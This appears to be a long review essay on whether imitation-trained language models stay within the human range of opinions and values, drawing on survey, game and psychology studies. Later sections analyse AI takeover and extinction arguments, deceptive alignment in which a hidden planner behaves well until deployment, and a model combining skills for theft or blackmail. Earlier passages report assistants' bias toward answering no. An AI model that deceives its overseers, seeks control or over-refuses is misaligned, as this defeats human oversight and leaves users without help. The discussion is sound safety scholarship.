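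Prompting the assistant to answer as a Russian changed its answers but didn't make them accurate. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, and 42% said it is acceptable. When answering as a Russian, the assistant chose "unacceptable" 73.9% of the time and "acceptable" 0.5% of the time. Durmus and colleagues also varied how much training on human feedback the model received and were surprised to find that this had no strong effect on whose opinions it resembled. The shift between groups in the OpenAI models may therefore not be typical of post-training.

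### Base models and assistants side by side

An assistant and the base model it was built from learned from the same web text, so comparing them shows what post-training changed. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared three such pairs of open models in *Emulate or Estimate?*. They asked 59 survey questions about economic issues in an interview, let the models reply freely, and used another language model to sort the replies into the survey's four options. In some interviews, the model answered as a member of a particular group, such as Republicans or Protestants.

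The table gives the average total variation distance between the model's answers and people's. A distance of 0 means a perfect match, and 1 means no overlap.

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 |

Picking among the four options at random gives 0.271, so the post-trained models matched people less well than random picking did, and the base models matched them about as well. But this measure ignores how far apart two options are. On a measure that gives credit for near misses, the base models beat random picking in 20 of 21 comparisons. Indecision alone therefore does not explain their similarity to people, though they do not come close to imitating people exactly.

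Judged by pairs of adjacent words, the post-trained models' replies were also 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' replies, even though the researchers had set the post-trained models' temperature to 1.5.

Base models roughly reproduced which groups disagree with which, but shrank the differences between them to about 70% of their real size. Post-trained models about doubled the differences. We would expect shrinking if the word "Republican" in the interview raised the weight on Republican writers but left some weight on everyone else. The doubling could come from sharpening each group's answers toward its majority view. For example, if 60% of one party and 40% of another support a policy, a model that always gives each party's majority view turns a gap of 20 percentage points into a gap of 100.

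Grief-Albert and colleagues offer another explanation, based on Marks and colleagues' idea that post-training selects one character, the assistant. When someone asks for a Republican's opinion, the reply comes from an assistant playing a Republican, so each group's views pass through the same character. They acknowledge that post-training might instead make outputs less varied without involving any character, and they can't distinguish the two explanations with their data.

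Post-trained models can still estimate how people's views are divided. When the researchers asked models what percentage of people would choose each option, the post-trained model was more accurate than its base model in two of the three pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, which they tested only on this task, was the most accurate, with a distance of 0.142. An assistant may therefore correctly estimate that a third of the public holds a view that the assistant itself almost never expresses.

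### When the spread disappears

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured the narrowing at each stage of post-training, using 10,000 answers that people in 12 countries gave to six World Values Survey questions. A model predicted each answer from a description of the respondent, about 60 words long, that covered age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and general outlook. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of people's answers to the same question in the same country, so a value of 1 means the model's answers varied as much as people's.

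| Model | Share of human spread | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| Tulu 3, after supervised instruction tuning | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| Tulu 3, final version | 0.60 | 50.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.60 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.65 | 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.87 | 43.0% |
| Always the most common answer to each question | 0 | 52.6% |

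Tulu 3 is an open assistant built from the Llama base model in the first row. Nearly all its narrowing happened in the first stage, supervised instruction tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples of an assistant's answers. This is compatible with the theory of exact imitation, since a model that copies a new and more uniform pool should become more uniform. It also means a developer can't avoid narrowing simply by leaving out reinforcement learning.

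The base model's answers varied about a fifth more than people's, and its typical error was larger than Tulu's. Its overall distribution of answers was still closer to people's than any other model's in the study. The exact ratios are uncertain because there were only six questions, but the gap between the base model and the first Tulu version is much larger than the margin of error.

None of the models in the table predicted individuals' answers better than always guessing the most common answer. Variety in a model's answers therefore doesn't show that it has matched views to the people who hold them.

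Ziaei then trained Tulu further on survey answers using direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over the other in each pair. Correct predictions rose to 57.9%, but the spread fell to 0.50. The model kept 70–87% of the spread in Western and other rich democracies in the sample but only 11% in Nigeria, which would make Nigerians appear to agree about almost everything.

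Attempts to restore the spread had little success. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of this model's answers and moved its spread from 0.50 to 0.51, so low temperature didn't cause the narrow spread. Reinforcement learning on a smaller model, with a reward designed around the distribution of answers, cut its spread from 0.73 to 0.21. Mixing answers from the trained model with answers from one without that training worked better, raising the spread from 0.51 to 0.62 on a separate set of answers, although the spread for Nigeria still reached only 0.36. Random answers would also widen the spread, but mixing slightly reduced the distance from people's real distribution, so some of the added variety was genuine.

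Other methods require people's answers. Ziaei reports that Kolluri and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 social-science experiments, and that its predictions for new studies were 26% closer to people's responses than the base model's. Krsteski and colleagues instead use a sample of real answers to correct a model's estimates afterwards.

Assistants are fairly good at estimating percentages, so a developer could also ask for these estimates and draw each answer at random in those proportions. This would restore the spread of answers to each question but lose the connections between answers to different questions, as happened when a model answered for Ana, Ben and Chi in separate conversations.

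### Games and moral dilemmas

Economic games make people choose between their own gain and someone else's. In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) had two versions of ChatGPT play six such games, 30 times in each role, and take a standard personality test. They compared the results with records from 108,314 people, of whom 88,595 had played the games. These players were mostly students.

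The chatbots nearly always made choices that some people also made, but their choices were more generous and less varied. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. ChatGPT-4 gave exactly half every time. Neither chatbot ever kept everything, although many people did. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate, 45% of people cooperated in the first round. The two chatbots did so 77% and 92% of the time. Xie (2024) later tested five other chatbots, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cooperated between 60% and 100% of the time. Four of the five cooperated at least 94% of the time, so companies that train their models separately have produced similar behaviour.

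Mei and colleagues also looked for a goal that would explain the chatbots' choices. The goal that fit best was giving equal weight to both players' winnings. No single goal fits people as well, because they differ more from one another.

The "Turing test" in the title compares an action by the chatbot with one by a randomly chosen person to see which is more common among people. ChatGPT-4 seemed more human than a random person by this test in five of eight roles. But a chatbot that always made the most common human choice would never lose, so a chatbot can pass the test while showing none of the population's variety.

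Mei and colleagues point out that comparing the spreads may be unfair, because the human figures come from many people who mostly played once and the chatbot's from one system that played 30 times. One person who played 30 times might vary just as little. The objection is a good one if we treat the chatbot as one more member of the population. But an exact imitator would in effect draw a new person for each fresh session, so its 30 games should look like the games of 30 people. ChatGPT's games varied less than that, which is unsurprising for a post-trained assistant.

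Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave several models the driverless-car dilemmas from the Moral Machine. Like people, the models generally preferred to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but here too their choices tended to be more uncompromising than people's.

Some assistants also have biases that people lack. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared four assistants with 285 people from a representative US sample, using 22 realistic dilemmas on topics such as whistleblowing, assisted suicide and saving water in a drought. The assistants were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They also had a stronger omission bias, which is a preference for doing nothing over acting.

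According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to change what they were doing. The assistants also chose it about half the time when it required a change, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. A test that used only questions of the latter kind would make the assistants seem almost perfectly altruistic.

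Most of the assistants also tended to answer no however the question was phrased. A user might ask whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate, or whether to stay in the meeting instead of helping. An assistant that says no to both has contradicted itself, even though each answer alone is well inside the choice range. With dilemmas adapted from an online forum, this change in wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the four assistants' by 9.8 to 33.7. With a shift of 33.7 points, an otherwise undecided assistant would recommend helping about 33% of the time if that required a yes and 67% if it required a no.

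Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot version had both biases strongly, while the base model did not. Neither did Centaur, a version trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that post-training created a pattern of answers that imitation had not.

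### A model trained on known participants

Centaur is the closest thing to a direct test of the central claim, because the last stage of its training was imitation of people whose choices are on record. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants. To make Centaur, they trained Llama 3.1 70B on this text, applying the usual imitation penalty only to the words that recorded a participant's choice, so the model learned to predict what people chose and not how experimenters write instructions.

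The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. Its average penalty on the new participants was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama before this training. Training therefore raised the typical probability the model gave to a person's actual choice from about 56% to 64%. Centaur also beat specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had built such a model.

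A model could fit human choices well on average and still vary less than people do, so Binz and colleagues had Centaur complete experiments on its own, with its earlier choices as input. In a game with two options whose payoffs were unknown, Centaur scored 54.1 on average (standard deviation 2.89) and people scored 52.8 (standard deviation 2.90).

Another task distinguishes people who repeat whatever was rewarded last time from people who plan using what they know about how the task works. Some people use only one of these strategies, and others mix the two. Centaur's runs included all three patterns. A model that averaged its demonstrators would have produced only the mixed strategy, just as the robots that averaged left and right drove into the obstacle. Centaur behaved as an exact imitator would within one conversation.

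Centaur also reproduced people's weaknesses. Participants in one study had predicted other people's moves in games better than an artificial player's. Centaur showed the same difficulty, correctly predicting 64% of people's moves and 35% of the artificial player's.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that researchers need to examine Centaur's training data before interpreting its performance. A model trained on thousands of people doing a task may predict the next participant's choices without sharing any of their mental processes. Binz and colleagues can answer part of this criticism, because Centaur also predicted people's choices in kinds of experiment missing from its training data, including one on moral decisions. The rest of the criticism matters more for psychology than for the question of ranges. If values are patterns of choice, the comparison requires only that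 the model reproduce those patterns, by whatever mechanism.

The more serious limitation is that most of the 160 experiments concern learning, memory and gambling. They show that a model trained to imitate a large pool of people can preserve the pool's averages, its spread and some of its distinct types of people, but not that it would do the same for opinions about lying.

Centaur also kept its variety after training on human choices, whereas Tulu lost some when Ziaei trained it on human survey answers. The training methods differed. Tulu had preference training, which doesn't train a model to match how often people give each answer. Ziaei also trained a smaller model by imitation, and its spread fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. But Ziaei measured this at temperature 0, where even a model that imitated people exactly would give only its most probable answer.

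### Matching a whole person

None of these results shows whether a model's complete set of answers resembles any real respondent's. Among the early surveys, Santurkar and colleagues came closest to testing this. For each model, they found the group it resembled most overall, then calculated the share of topics on which it also resembled that group most. Averaged over traits such as income and religion, the share ranged from 39% to 62% depending on the model. The researchers call the result a "patchwork of disparate opinions". For example, the models that were liberal overall gave conservative answers about religion.

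That could mean the models' combinations of views match no real person's, but individuals have mixed views too. Plenty of people are liberal about most subjects and conservative about religion. To judge whether 62% is low, we would need the same figure for individual respondents.

A model can come fairly close to a real person's profile when the conversation includes detailed information about that person. Ziaei's models did badly with 60 words of description, but according to the same paper, Park and colleagues gave a model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each participant, and it predicted that person's survey answers 85% as accurately as the person reproduced them two weeks later. If a participant repeated 80% of her own answers, the model would get about 68% right.

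*BehaviorBench* (2026) sets related tasks. In one, a model is given 49 of a person's 50 answers to a personality test and predicts the last. In another, it is given a person's moves in several economic games and predicts their move in a different game. Success would show that the model has learned how people's answers correlate, but not that the answers an assistant gives for itself correlate in the same way.

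Existing surveys would allow a simple, direct test of whether a model's combination of answers falls within the human range. A researcher could have the model answer a whole questionnaire in one conversation, then count how many of its answers differ from those of the most similar respondent. She could repeat the count for each respondent and the person most similar to them. If the model differed from its closest match no more than people usually differ from theirs, its combination of answers would be no more unusual than a typical person's. The published comparisons don't appear to include this test, so the evidence on this question is mostly indirect.

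### Whether surveys can measure a model's values

A survey designed for people may not measure the same thing in a model. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgements. They also found that the way earlier studies presented the options had biased the results, and concluded that those studies' claims about models' moral judgements "cannot be upheld".

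This is a serious problem for any study that used one wording. It is less serious for the opinion surveys, since Santurkar and colleagues reordered the options and changed the prompts without changing their main findings. Grief-Albert and colleagues let the models reply in their own words instead of choosing from options, and found the same advantage for base models as when they measured the probabilities of labelled options. Free replies added a different source of error, because the language model that sorted them agreed only moderately well with a human expert. In the study by Cheung and colleagues, sensitivity to wording was itself the finding. If an assistant's advice depends on whether the user asks about leaving or staying, it has no stable position on that dilemma to compare with people's.

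A model's survey answers may also differ from its behavior. On the personality test, ChatGPT-4 scored as more agreeable than only 32% of people, yet in the games it was more generous than most. These results may be consistent, since people can also be disagreeable and generous, and Mei and colleagues treat the two traits as distinct. But the chatbots couldn't receive money, so the researchers asked what they would do in the games, while many studies of people use real payments. The gap between answers and behavior is smaller when a model gives advice, because the advice is the behavior that matters. Survey answers are weak evidence of how a program will act when it spends a user's money or sends messages.

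Assistants sometimes decline to answer. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, models occasionally replied that they had no moral preferences, and the researchers then told them to choose an option. A forced answer may not reflect how the assistant behaves when a user raises the subject. Forced answers probably had little effect on the early US survey, because models rarely refused in its multiple-choice format. But in ordinary conversation, an assistant may usually respond to a moral disagreement by declining to take sides, and a survey that excludes this response would then omit the assistant's most common behavior.

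The respondents also aren't the demonstrators. A representative survey gives a retired farmer the same weight as a man who posts online all day, but web text contains more from the man who posts. The public's views also change, and the economic survey that Grief-Albert and colleagues used dates from 2019, while the models learned from text written as late as 2024 or 2025. A base model's answers may therefore differ from the public's even if it perfectly imitates the people who wrote its training text. Comparing a base model with the assistant built from it avoids this problem, since both started from the same text, but only shows what post-training changed. Centaur and the models that Ziaei trained on survey answers largely avoid the problem, because the researchers compared them with people from the same experiments or survey that supplied their later training data.

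Even comparisons between a base model and the assistant trained from it aren't perfectly controlled. The base model continues a transcript, while the assistant is told to play a part, so some of the difference between them may come from the prompts. Companies also don't release the base versions of their most capable models, so outside researchers can't tell whether those models lose as much of the population's variety in post-training as the smaller open ones do.

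## Whether the range holds in situations no demonstrator faced

Surveys and games compare models with people on questions that people have already answered. A model in use will also face situations that no demonstrator faced. Imitation training doesn't settle what the model does there, because the average penalty depends only on what it does in recorded situations. With 20 unrecorded situations and a yes-or-no choice in each, over a million sets of answers fit the demonstrations equally well.

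The design of the network and the training procedure favour some of those sets over others, usually ones that follow from simple rules. But several simple rules can fit the same record. Suppose every shop clerk in a pool returned every overpayment, and the largest was £500. The clerks might always return money that isn't theirs, or return it unless the sum would change their lives, or return it only when somebody might check. These rules give different answers for an overpayment of £5 million that nobody would notice. The record doesn't show which rule the clerks follow, or which one the model has learned.

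In a situation no demonstrator faced, the choice range has to mean the span of probabilities with which the demonstrators would act if they did face it, and nobody can observe that. Almost every conversation is new word for word, and language models cope with most of them. Problems arise when a situation only weakly resembles the recorded ones. Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that many safety failures are wrong behaviour under changed conditions, which a system in general use will inevitably meet.

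### What people have never done

Cohen and Hutter think we can still rule out human extinction, because no human has ever taken total control of humanity and very few people would let everyone die if they did. Since training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, they think anyone who predicts extinction must justify each step of the argument very carefully.

Cohen and colleagues limit their claim to extinction and to imitators that copy people well. Such an imitator could still pad its expenses or flatter its boss, as many people do. They also exclude reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, because developers train those to be competent instead of human-like, and they think a sufficiently capable one could plausibly make extinction likely. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems don't settle the claim about pure imitators,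 because reinforcement learning had also shaped those agents. In 2025, Cohen and colleagues had already said this of all leading language models.

A weakness in the first half of the argument is that people may have failed to take total control only because they couldn't. A commenter called Matthew raised this objection when Cohen and Hutter's paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, saying that we have "zero data" on what people would do with that much power.

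Suppose none of 1,000 people has ever stolen from a bank's computers. If all of them could have, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of similar people would. If only ten had the skill, the limit rises to 26%. If none had the skill, their record gives no limit. The demonstrators' record likewise gives no limit on how many people would take total control over humanity, because none of them has been able to.

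Another commenter replied that extra wealth adds little to most people's happiness, so few want power on that scale, and a good imitator would share their lack of interest. Matthew agreed about diminishing returns, but he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without others' broad consent, provided they could keep and spend it. Both were guessing. Matthew also thinks imitation learning is probably safe, but only because he doubts it will produce AIs with such powers.

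The second half is better supported, because people's attitudes to human extinction show in how they live and what they say now. But "very few humans" refers to people in general, and an imitator that had just seized control would no longer be imitating people in general. Suppose one demonstrator in 1,000 would accept extinction, and that with the model's abilities such a person would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of seizing control, compared with one in a million for everyone else. Once the imitator had seized control, the weight on demonstrators who would accept extinction would rise from 0.1% to about 17%, just as a telltale abbreviation raised the weight on nurses.

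The probability of both steps is still only one in five million. The argument therefore gives reason to expect no extinction in a single run, although developers run their models a great many times. It gives much less reason to expect that an imitator would treat people well once it had control.

### Planning without human limits

Cohen and Hutter go on to restate and answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion. One comes from *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), by the machine-learning researcher David Krueger. Krueger argues that because people plan, a flexible model that favours simple explanations should learn something like human planning, but probably won't learn it exactly. A person might plan only a few years ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, while the model learns a version without those limits. Krueger was quite unsure how serious this is, and allowed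 that mistakes in imitating people might be harmless.

The worry depends on unlimited planning being simpler than human planning, which is plausible because "get as much as possible" is a shorter instruction than "get a fair amount, then stop". Cohen and Hutter answer that the two are easy to tell apart, since even someone who agonises over a paper for hours acts very differently from a planner who would take over the world to make sure the paper was good. They also doubt that a model would explain people's behaviour as human planning in most contexts and perfect planning in a few, because that explanation is more complicated than human planning throughout.

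Simplicity helps an explanation only once, but its prediction errors add up over every example. If the unlimited planner takes 1,000 fewer bits to describe but needs a tenth of a bit more to encode each recorded decision, its advantage is gone after 10,000 decisions, far fewer than large pools contain.

This works only for limits that show in the record. Suppose a fundraiser tries to raise as much as she can but would lose interest at about £1 billion, and her best year brought in £2 million. "More is always better" and "more is better up to £1 billion" both fit every decision she has made, so data about her can't correct a model that learned the shorter rule. Records of people who have had a billion pounds may help, but no record covers sums or powers that no one has held.

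A network might also learn that people plan before it learns how lazily they do it, and for a while it would plan more relentlessly than any of the demonstrators. More training should correct this for ordinary decisions, but it has no direct effect on decisions unlike any in the pool.

### Predicting people and thinking like them

An imitator could also produce human behaviour by a very inhuman process. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting what someone will write is harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The author only had to multiply, but a model predicting the primes from left to right has to factor the product, which for large primes is far beyond any person.

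To predict a careless writer's errors, a model has to learn which errors that writer makes. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who can play a bungler without being one. He concludes that it would be surprising if such models came to think like people.

The argument shows that imitation training can keep rewarding ability beyond the human level. Several commenters accepted this but rejected the rest of the argument, because the difficulty of a training task doesn't show what the trained model is like inside. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that people predict their next sensations in the same sense that AIs predict the next token, so calling AIs next-token predictors doesn't distinguish them from people.

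The actress analogy is more relevant to the question of ranges than the primes example. An actress with a script speaks the character's lines, but without one she has to improvise, and what she says then depends on how well she understands the character and whether she has aims of her own. Yudkowsky's argument gives a reason to doubt that a model extends human behaviour as a human would, but it doesn't show in which direction the model would depart.

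Yudkowsky does specify a direction in two other arguments, as Cohen and Hutter restate them. In one, good prediction requires choosing what to think about, so some part of the model pursues accurate prediction. Almost any goal is easier to reach with total control of humanity, so that part seeks control. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part has only ever observed its choices affecting the computation around it. All its experience fits a simple picture of the world in which those choices have no effects outside the computation, so the part would have no reason to adopt a more complicated picture and act on it.

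The other argument is that a model that can imitate people working out how to reach a goal must contain the ability to do that, and that this ability will identify controlling people as the best way to reach its goal. Cohen and Hutter answer that human planning is "a bit lazy", and that a plan has no effect unless someone carries it out. For example, part of the model might work out which emails would get a factory built, but that won't happen unless somebody sends them.

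Developers now connect models to email accounts, but a pure imitator would send only what it predicts a person would send. Any plan it had could therefore affect the world only through messages that look human. This restricts sudden, inhuman schemes, but it doesn't rule out harmful emails, since people write those too.

#### A planner that waits

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) raised the possibility of deceptive alignment. A network trained to imitate people might come to contain a planner with its own goals, which imitates them accurately during training so that training leaves it unchanged. The planner would then pursue those goals once developers put the model to use. Because its record during training would be perfect, comparing its behavior with the pooled demonstrations couldn't distinguish it from an honest imitator.

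Cohen and Hutter point out that the paper's examples come from reinforcement learning and that it claims only that deception might happen. They then make two objections. The first is that the planner must believe that it will still exist after the next adjustment to the network and that its outputs affect that adjustment. Imitation requires neither belief, since a part of the network could predict the next act without them.

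Their other objection is that the planner couldn't stop training from replacing it. The network must contain something that works out what a person would do, and during training the planner only approves the result, which they consider trivial. Training should therefore reuse the planner's part of the network for something that improves prediction. They say this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how developers build the network.

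I find the first objection more convincing. A part of the network that never changes a prediction during training adds nothing to the penalty, so removing it doesn't directly reduce the penalty. Training may still remove it by reusing its space or by shrinking unused connections, but neither is certain. It is harder to explain why such a planner would form. The beliefs it needs are less exotic than they were, because the web now has a lot of text on how developers train language models, and a model must understand some of that text to predict it. But a model can understand how such training works without having a goal that extends beyond it. Deceptive alignment in a pure imitator remains possible, but nobody has given a strong reason to expect it.

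#### Stories and hidden senders

Cohen and Hutter draw another argument from a story Gwern Branwen published in 2022. The argument is that an imitator might come to treat its own recent outputs as the start of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continue it in the usual way, with the AI taking over. Cohen and Hutter answer that this is unlikely unless someone sets it up deliberately. Even then, they argue, the imitator would write what a human author would write, and no human author knows how to take over the real world.

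That protects us from a model carrying out the story's ending, but not from the harmful acts that lead up to it. An author who can't conquer the world can still write a convincing blackmail letter, and a model with an email account could send it. Fiction also matters because no demonstrator has ruled humanity, but many have written characters who do. If a model ever had such power, the most relevant text in its training data might be novels about tyrants.

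The last of the six arguments, from Paul Christiano, concerns a predictor that considers every possible explanation of its data. One explanation is that intelligent beings in another world are producing the data, hoping that a predictor somewhere is trying to explain exactly these observations. At a moment of their choosing, the beings could insert a false prediction that leads people to build an AI serving the beings' interests. Christiano thinks only that the argument might be correct for the systems people will actually build.

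Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick our world from some collection of worlds worth influencing. An explanation in which the data come directly from that collection leaves out the beings, so it is simpler. They add that if the version with the beings were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives. The dispute depends on which programs are short, which Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about when discussing treacherous hypotheses. It has little bearing on networks that don't search through all possible explanations.

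### When the model can't do what people do

So far we have assumed that the model has at least the abilities of the people it copies. When it lacks some of them, even the meaning of imitation becomes unclear. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano first explains that an AI that predicts what its user would do and then does it is appealing because it "never does anything you wouldn't do", but he then gives an example in which this guarantee is worthless.

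A person stacks blocks in about 3 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time; the other 5% of the time, the pile collapses. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over almost the same way the person does. Because the person never stacks slowly, the robot's best imitation by several natural measures is to fail every time. Its divergence from the person is then $\ln(1/0.05)$, or about 3 nats. If it ever stacked slowly, the divergence would be infinite.

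The robot performs only acts that the person sometimes performs, but it fails 100% of the time and the person fails 5% of the time, so it is far outside the range of its only demonstrator. The user wants it to stack the blocks slowly, which is also outside the range. Christiano concludes that we have no guarantee of staying inside the range and shouldn't want one.

Something similar happens with honesty. Suppose every scholar in a pool cites only real articles, with the reference open in front of her. A model trained on their writing learns what citations look like but doesn't retain which article supports which claim. Where a citation belongs, it spreads its probability over plausible names and years, and most of the citations it produces don't exist. It would be honest to write "I can't recall the reference", but the scholars never needed to write that. The model has acquired a vice that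 no demonstrator had, in a situation that looks familiar from outside but is new because the writer lacks the reference.

Christiano mainly suggests falling back on maximization, for example by inferring the person's goal or having someone rate how well an act reproduces the intended behaviour. He also suggests training the AI on a person who already has help from another AI, so that the demonstrations show what a more capable team would do. Either method could get the blocks stacked. But once the model maximizes a score, its behaviour depends on whether the score is right, and the choice range no longer limits it.

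### People in unfamiliar circumstances

Even if a model acted in new situations exactly as its demonstrators would, we might dislike the result. Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, observes that machine-learning systems often fail in conditions unlike those they learned in, and sees no reason to think that human values are different. People's moral instincts formed under a narrow range of conditions. Someone who is decent as a neighbour may behave terribly with absolute power, and a model that imitated her perfectly would do the same.

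Some new situations are more puzzling than tempting. Almost everyone agrees that each adult should have one vote, but that rule comes from a world in which nobody can copy a voter. If a person could run a thousand copies of herself on a computer, the rule might give her a thousand votes or one, and we can't tell from past elections which is fair. Carlsmith argues more generally in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that people will have to extend their concepts to a world transformed by AI, and will probably want AI's help. A model that faithfully imitated people would share the confusion of those who asked it for help.

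*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* offers some comfort by arguing that if people can bring about a good future, AIs that are sufficiently like people probably can too. If people can't, we are in trouble whatever we build. This seems right for an AI that resembles people and also works under the conditions that keep people decent. The pooled demonstrations record how people behave under those conditions, where someone who has a frightening idea can sleep on it and her friends have days to talk her out of it. An imitator working 100 times as fast gets through a year of decisions in under four days, and it may have only copies of itself to consult.

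### What pooling adds

Demonstrators who nearly agree in familiar situations can disagree widely in a new one. In the table, three people keep their promises to friends almost equally often, but for different reasons. The last column gives the chance that each would keep a promise made to a computer program that no longer exists.

| Reason for keeping promises | To a friend | To a deleted program |
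|---|---|---|
| A promise binds whoever made it | 97% | 97% |
| Breaking a promise hurts someone | 96% | 40% |
| People find out | 95% | 5% |
| Equal mixture | 96% | 47% |

The choice range is two percentage points wide for promises to the friend and 92 for promises to the program. A model trained only on promises to friends might keep its word to the program 96% of the time, or 5%, depending on which reason it learned. Both figures are within the range, so being inside it means very little in this case. Real pools also contain people's explanations of their reasons and their arguments about imaginary cases, and a model can learn from these. But the explanations may be inaccurate, since the man who fears being found out will probably say that he keeps promises on principle.

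Pooling also combines abilities. Suppose a theft requires one demonstrator who can find a flaw in a bank's software, another who can move money unnoticed and a third who can write a persuasive letter. If each would agree to it 10% of the time, independently of the others, all three would agree 0.1% of the time. A model that has all three skills and is only as willing as each demonstrator would commit the theft 10% of the time, a hundred times as often as the team, because it doesn't need help from people who might refuse.

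An exact imitator's rule for reweighting its demonstrators during a conversation doesn't apply here. If the conversation already shows all three skills at an expert level, no demonstrator could have produced it, and every weight becomes zero divided by zero. A real network would still produce an output. It may have learned that people who write expertly about software flaws usually follow their profession's rules, in which case it would reproduce their restraint along with their skill. But it might also combine the expert's skill with the attitudes of someone who never had to learn those rules. The experiments on combining facts had a right answer that no expert knew, but in the theft example the model's restraint depends on which people's attitudes it carries over.

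### Whether safe motives must be human

These gaps matter most if safety requires a model to share human values in every situation. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith doubts that it does. Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, says he speaks only for himself. He examines Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange, inhuman drives that happen to earn high scores in training. They argue that these drives will lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems or in very different conditions.

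Carlsmith isn't sure the drives will be so strange. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which rewarded people for having descendants without giving them the concept of genetic fitness. But language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, from human text, so later training can build on them. A model that knows what honesty means isn't necessarily honest, but it is more likely to be motivated by honesty. He adds that the misbehaviour seen by late 2025 mostly served recognisable human goals, such as finishing a task. He thinks people who count bad incidents as evidence that AI is hard to make safe should also count good behaviour in new conditions as evidence that it is easier.

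Much of that good behaviour comes from assistants that went through post-training, so it doesn't show what imitation alone achieves. But it does count against the idea that models behave unpredictably in any situation outside their training data.

Carlsmith still finds it plausible that the motives of current AIs are quite alien, and asks whether that would doom us. People successfully use programs that classify photographs, even though these programs make mistakes no person would make, such as when someone alters an image to fool them. The programs don't have to match human judgement on every picture, and people would disagree about some pictures anyway. By the same reasoning, a model could be outside its demonstrators' range in many odd situations and still be safe, provided it behaves well in the dangerous situations it actually faces.

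He wants an AI to follow instructions and refuse to do certain things, such as resist being shut down, which is a narrower aim than giving it good values. He compares this with a person who won't tell a lie now, even if refusing means that she will tell five later. She isn't trying to minimize the number of lies in the world, so she has no reason to seize power to prevent lying. The usual argument for expecting AIs to seek power applies about equally to an AI with perfect long-term goals, because power would help it achieve them. On this view, copying the best person's goals could be more dangerous than copying an ordinary person's refusals.

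Carlsmith accepts that refusals have their own weakness. An AI that pursues a long-term goal may find a harmful route that its prohibitions don't cover. For example, an AI that won't lie might mislead people with carefully chosen truths. The more routes an AI has, the more likely it is that its rules fail to block one of them, even if it follows human moral rules closely. He therefore wants developers to limit what an AI is able to do as well as what it is willing to do.

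He also concedes that alien motives make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in new conditions, and calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on such motives in AIs smarter than people. A developer who knows that a model reasons much as people do can guess how it will treat a deleted program or a thousand copies of one voter by asking what people would do. If the model only matches people in the recorded demonstrations, she has to test it in each new kind of situation, and she can't safely set up the most dangerous ones.
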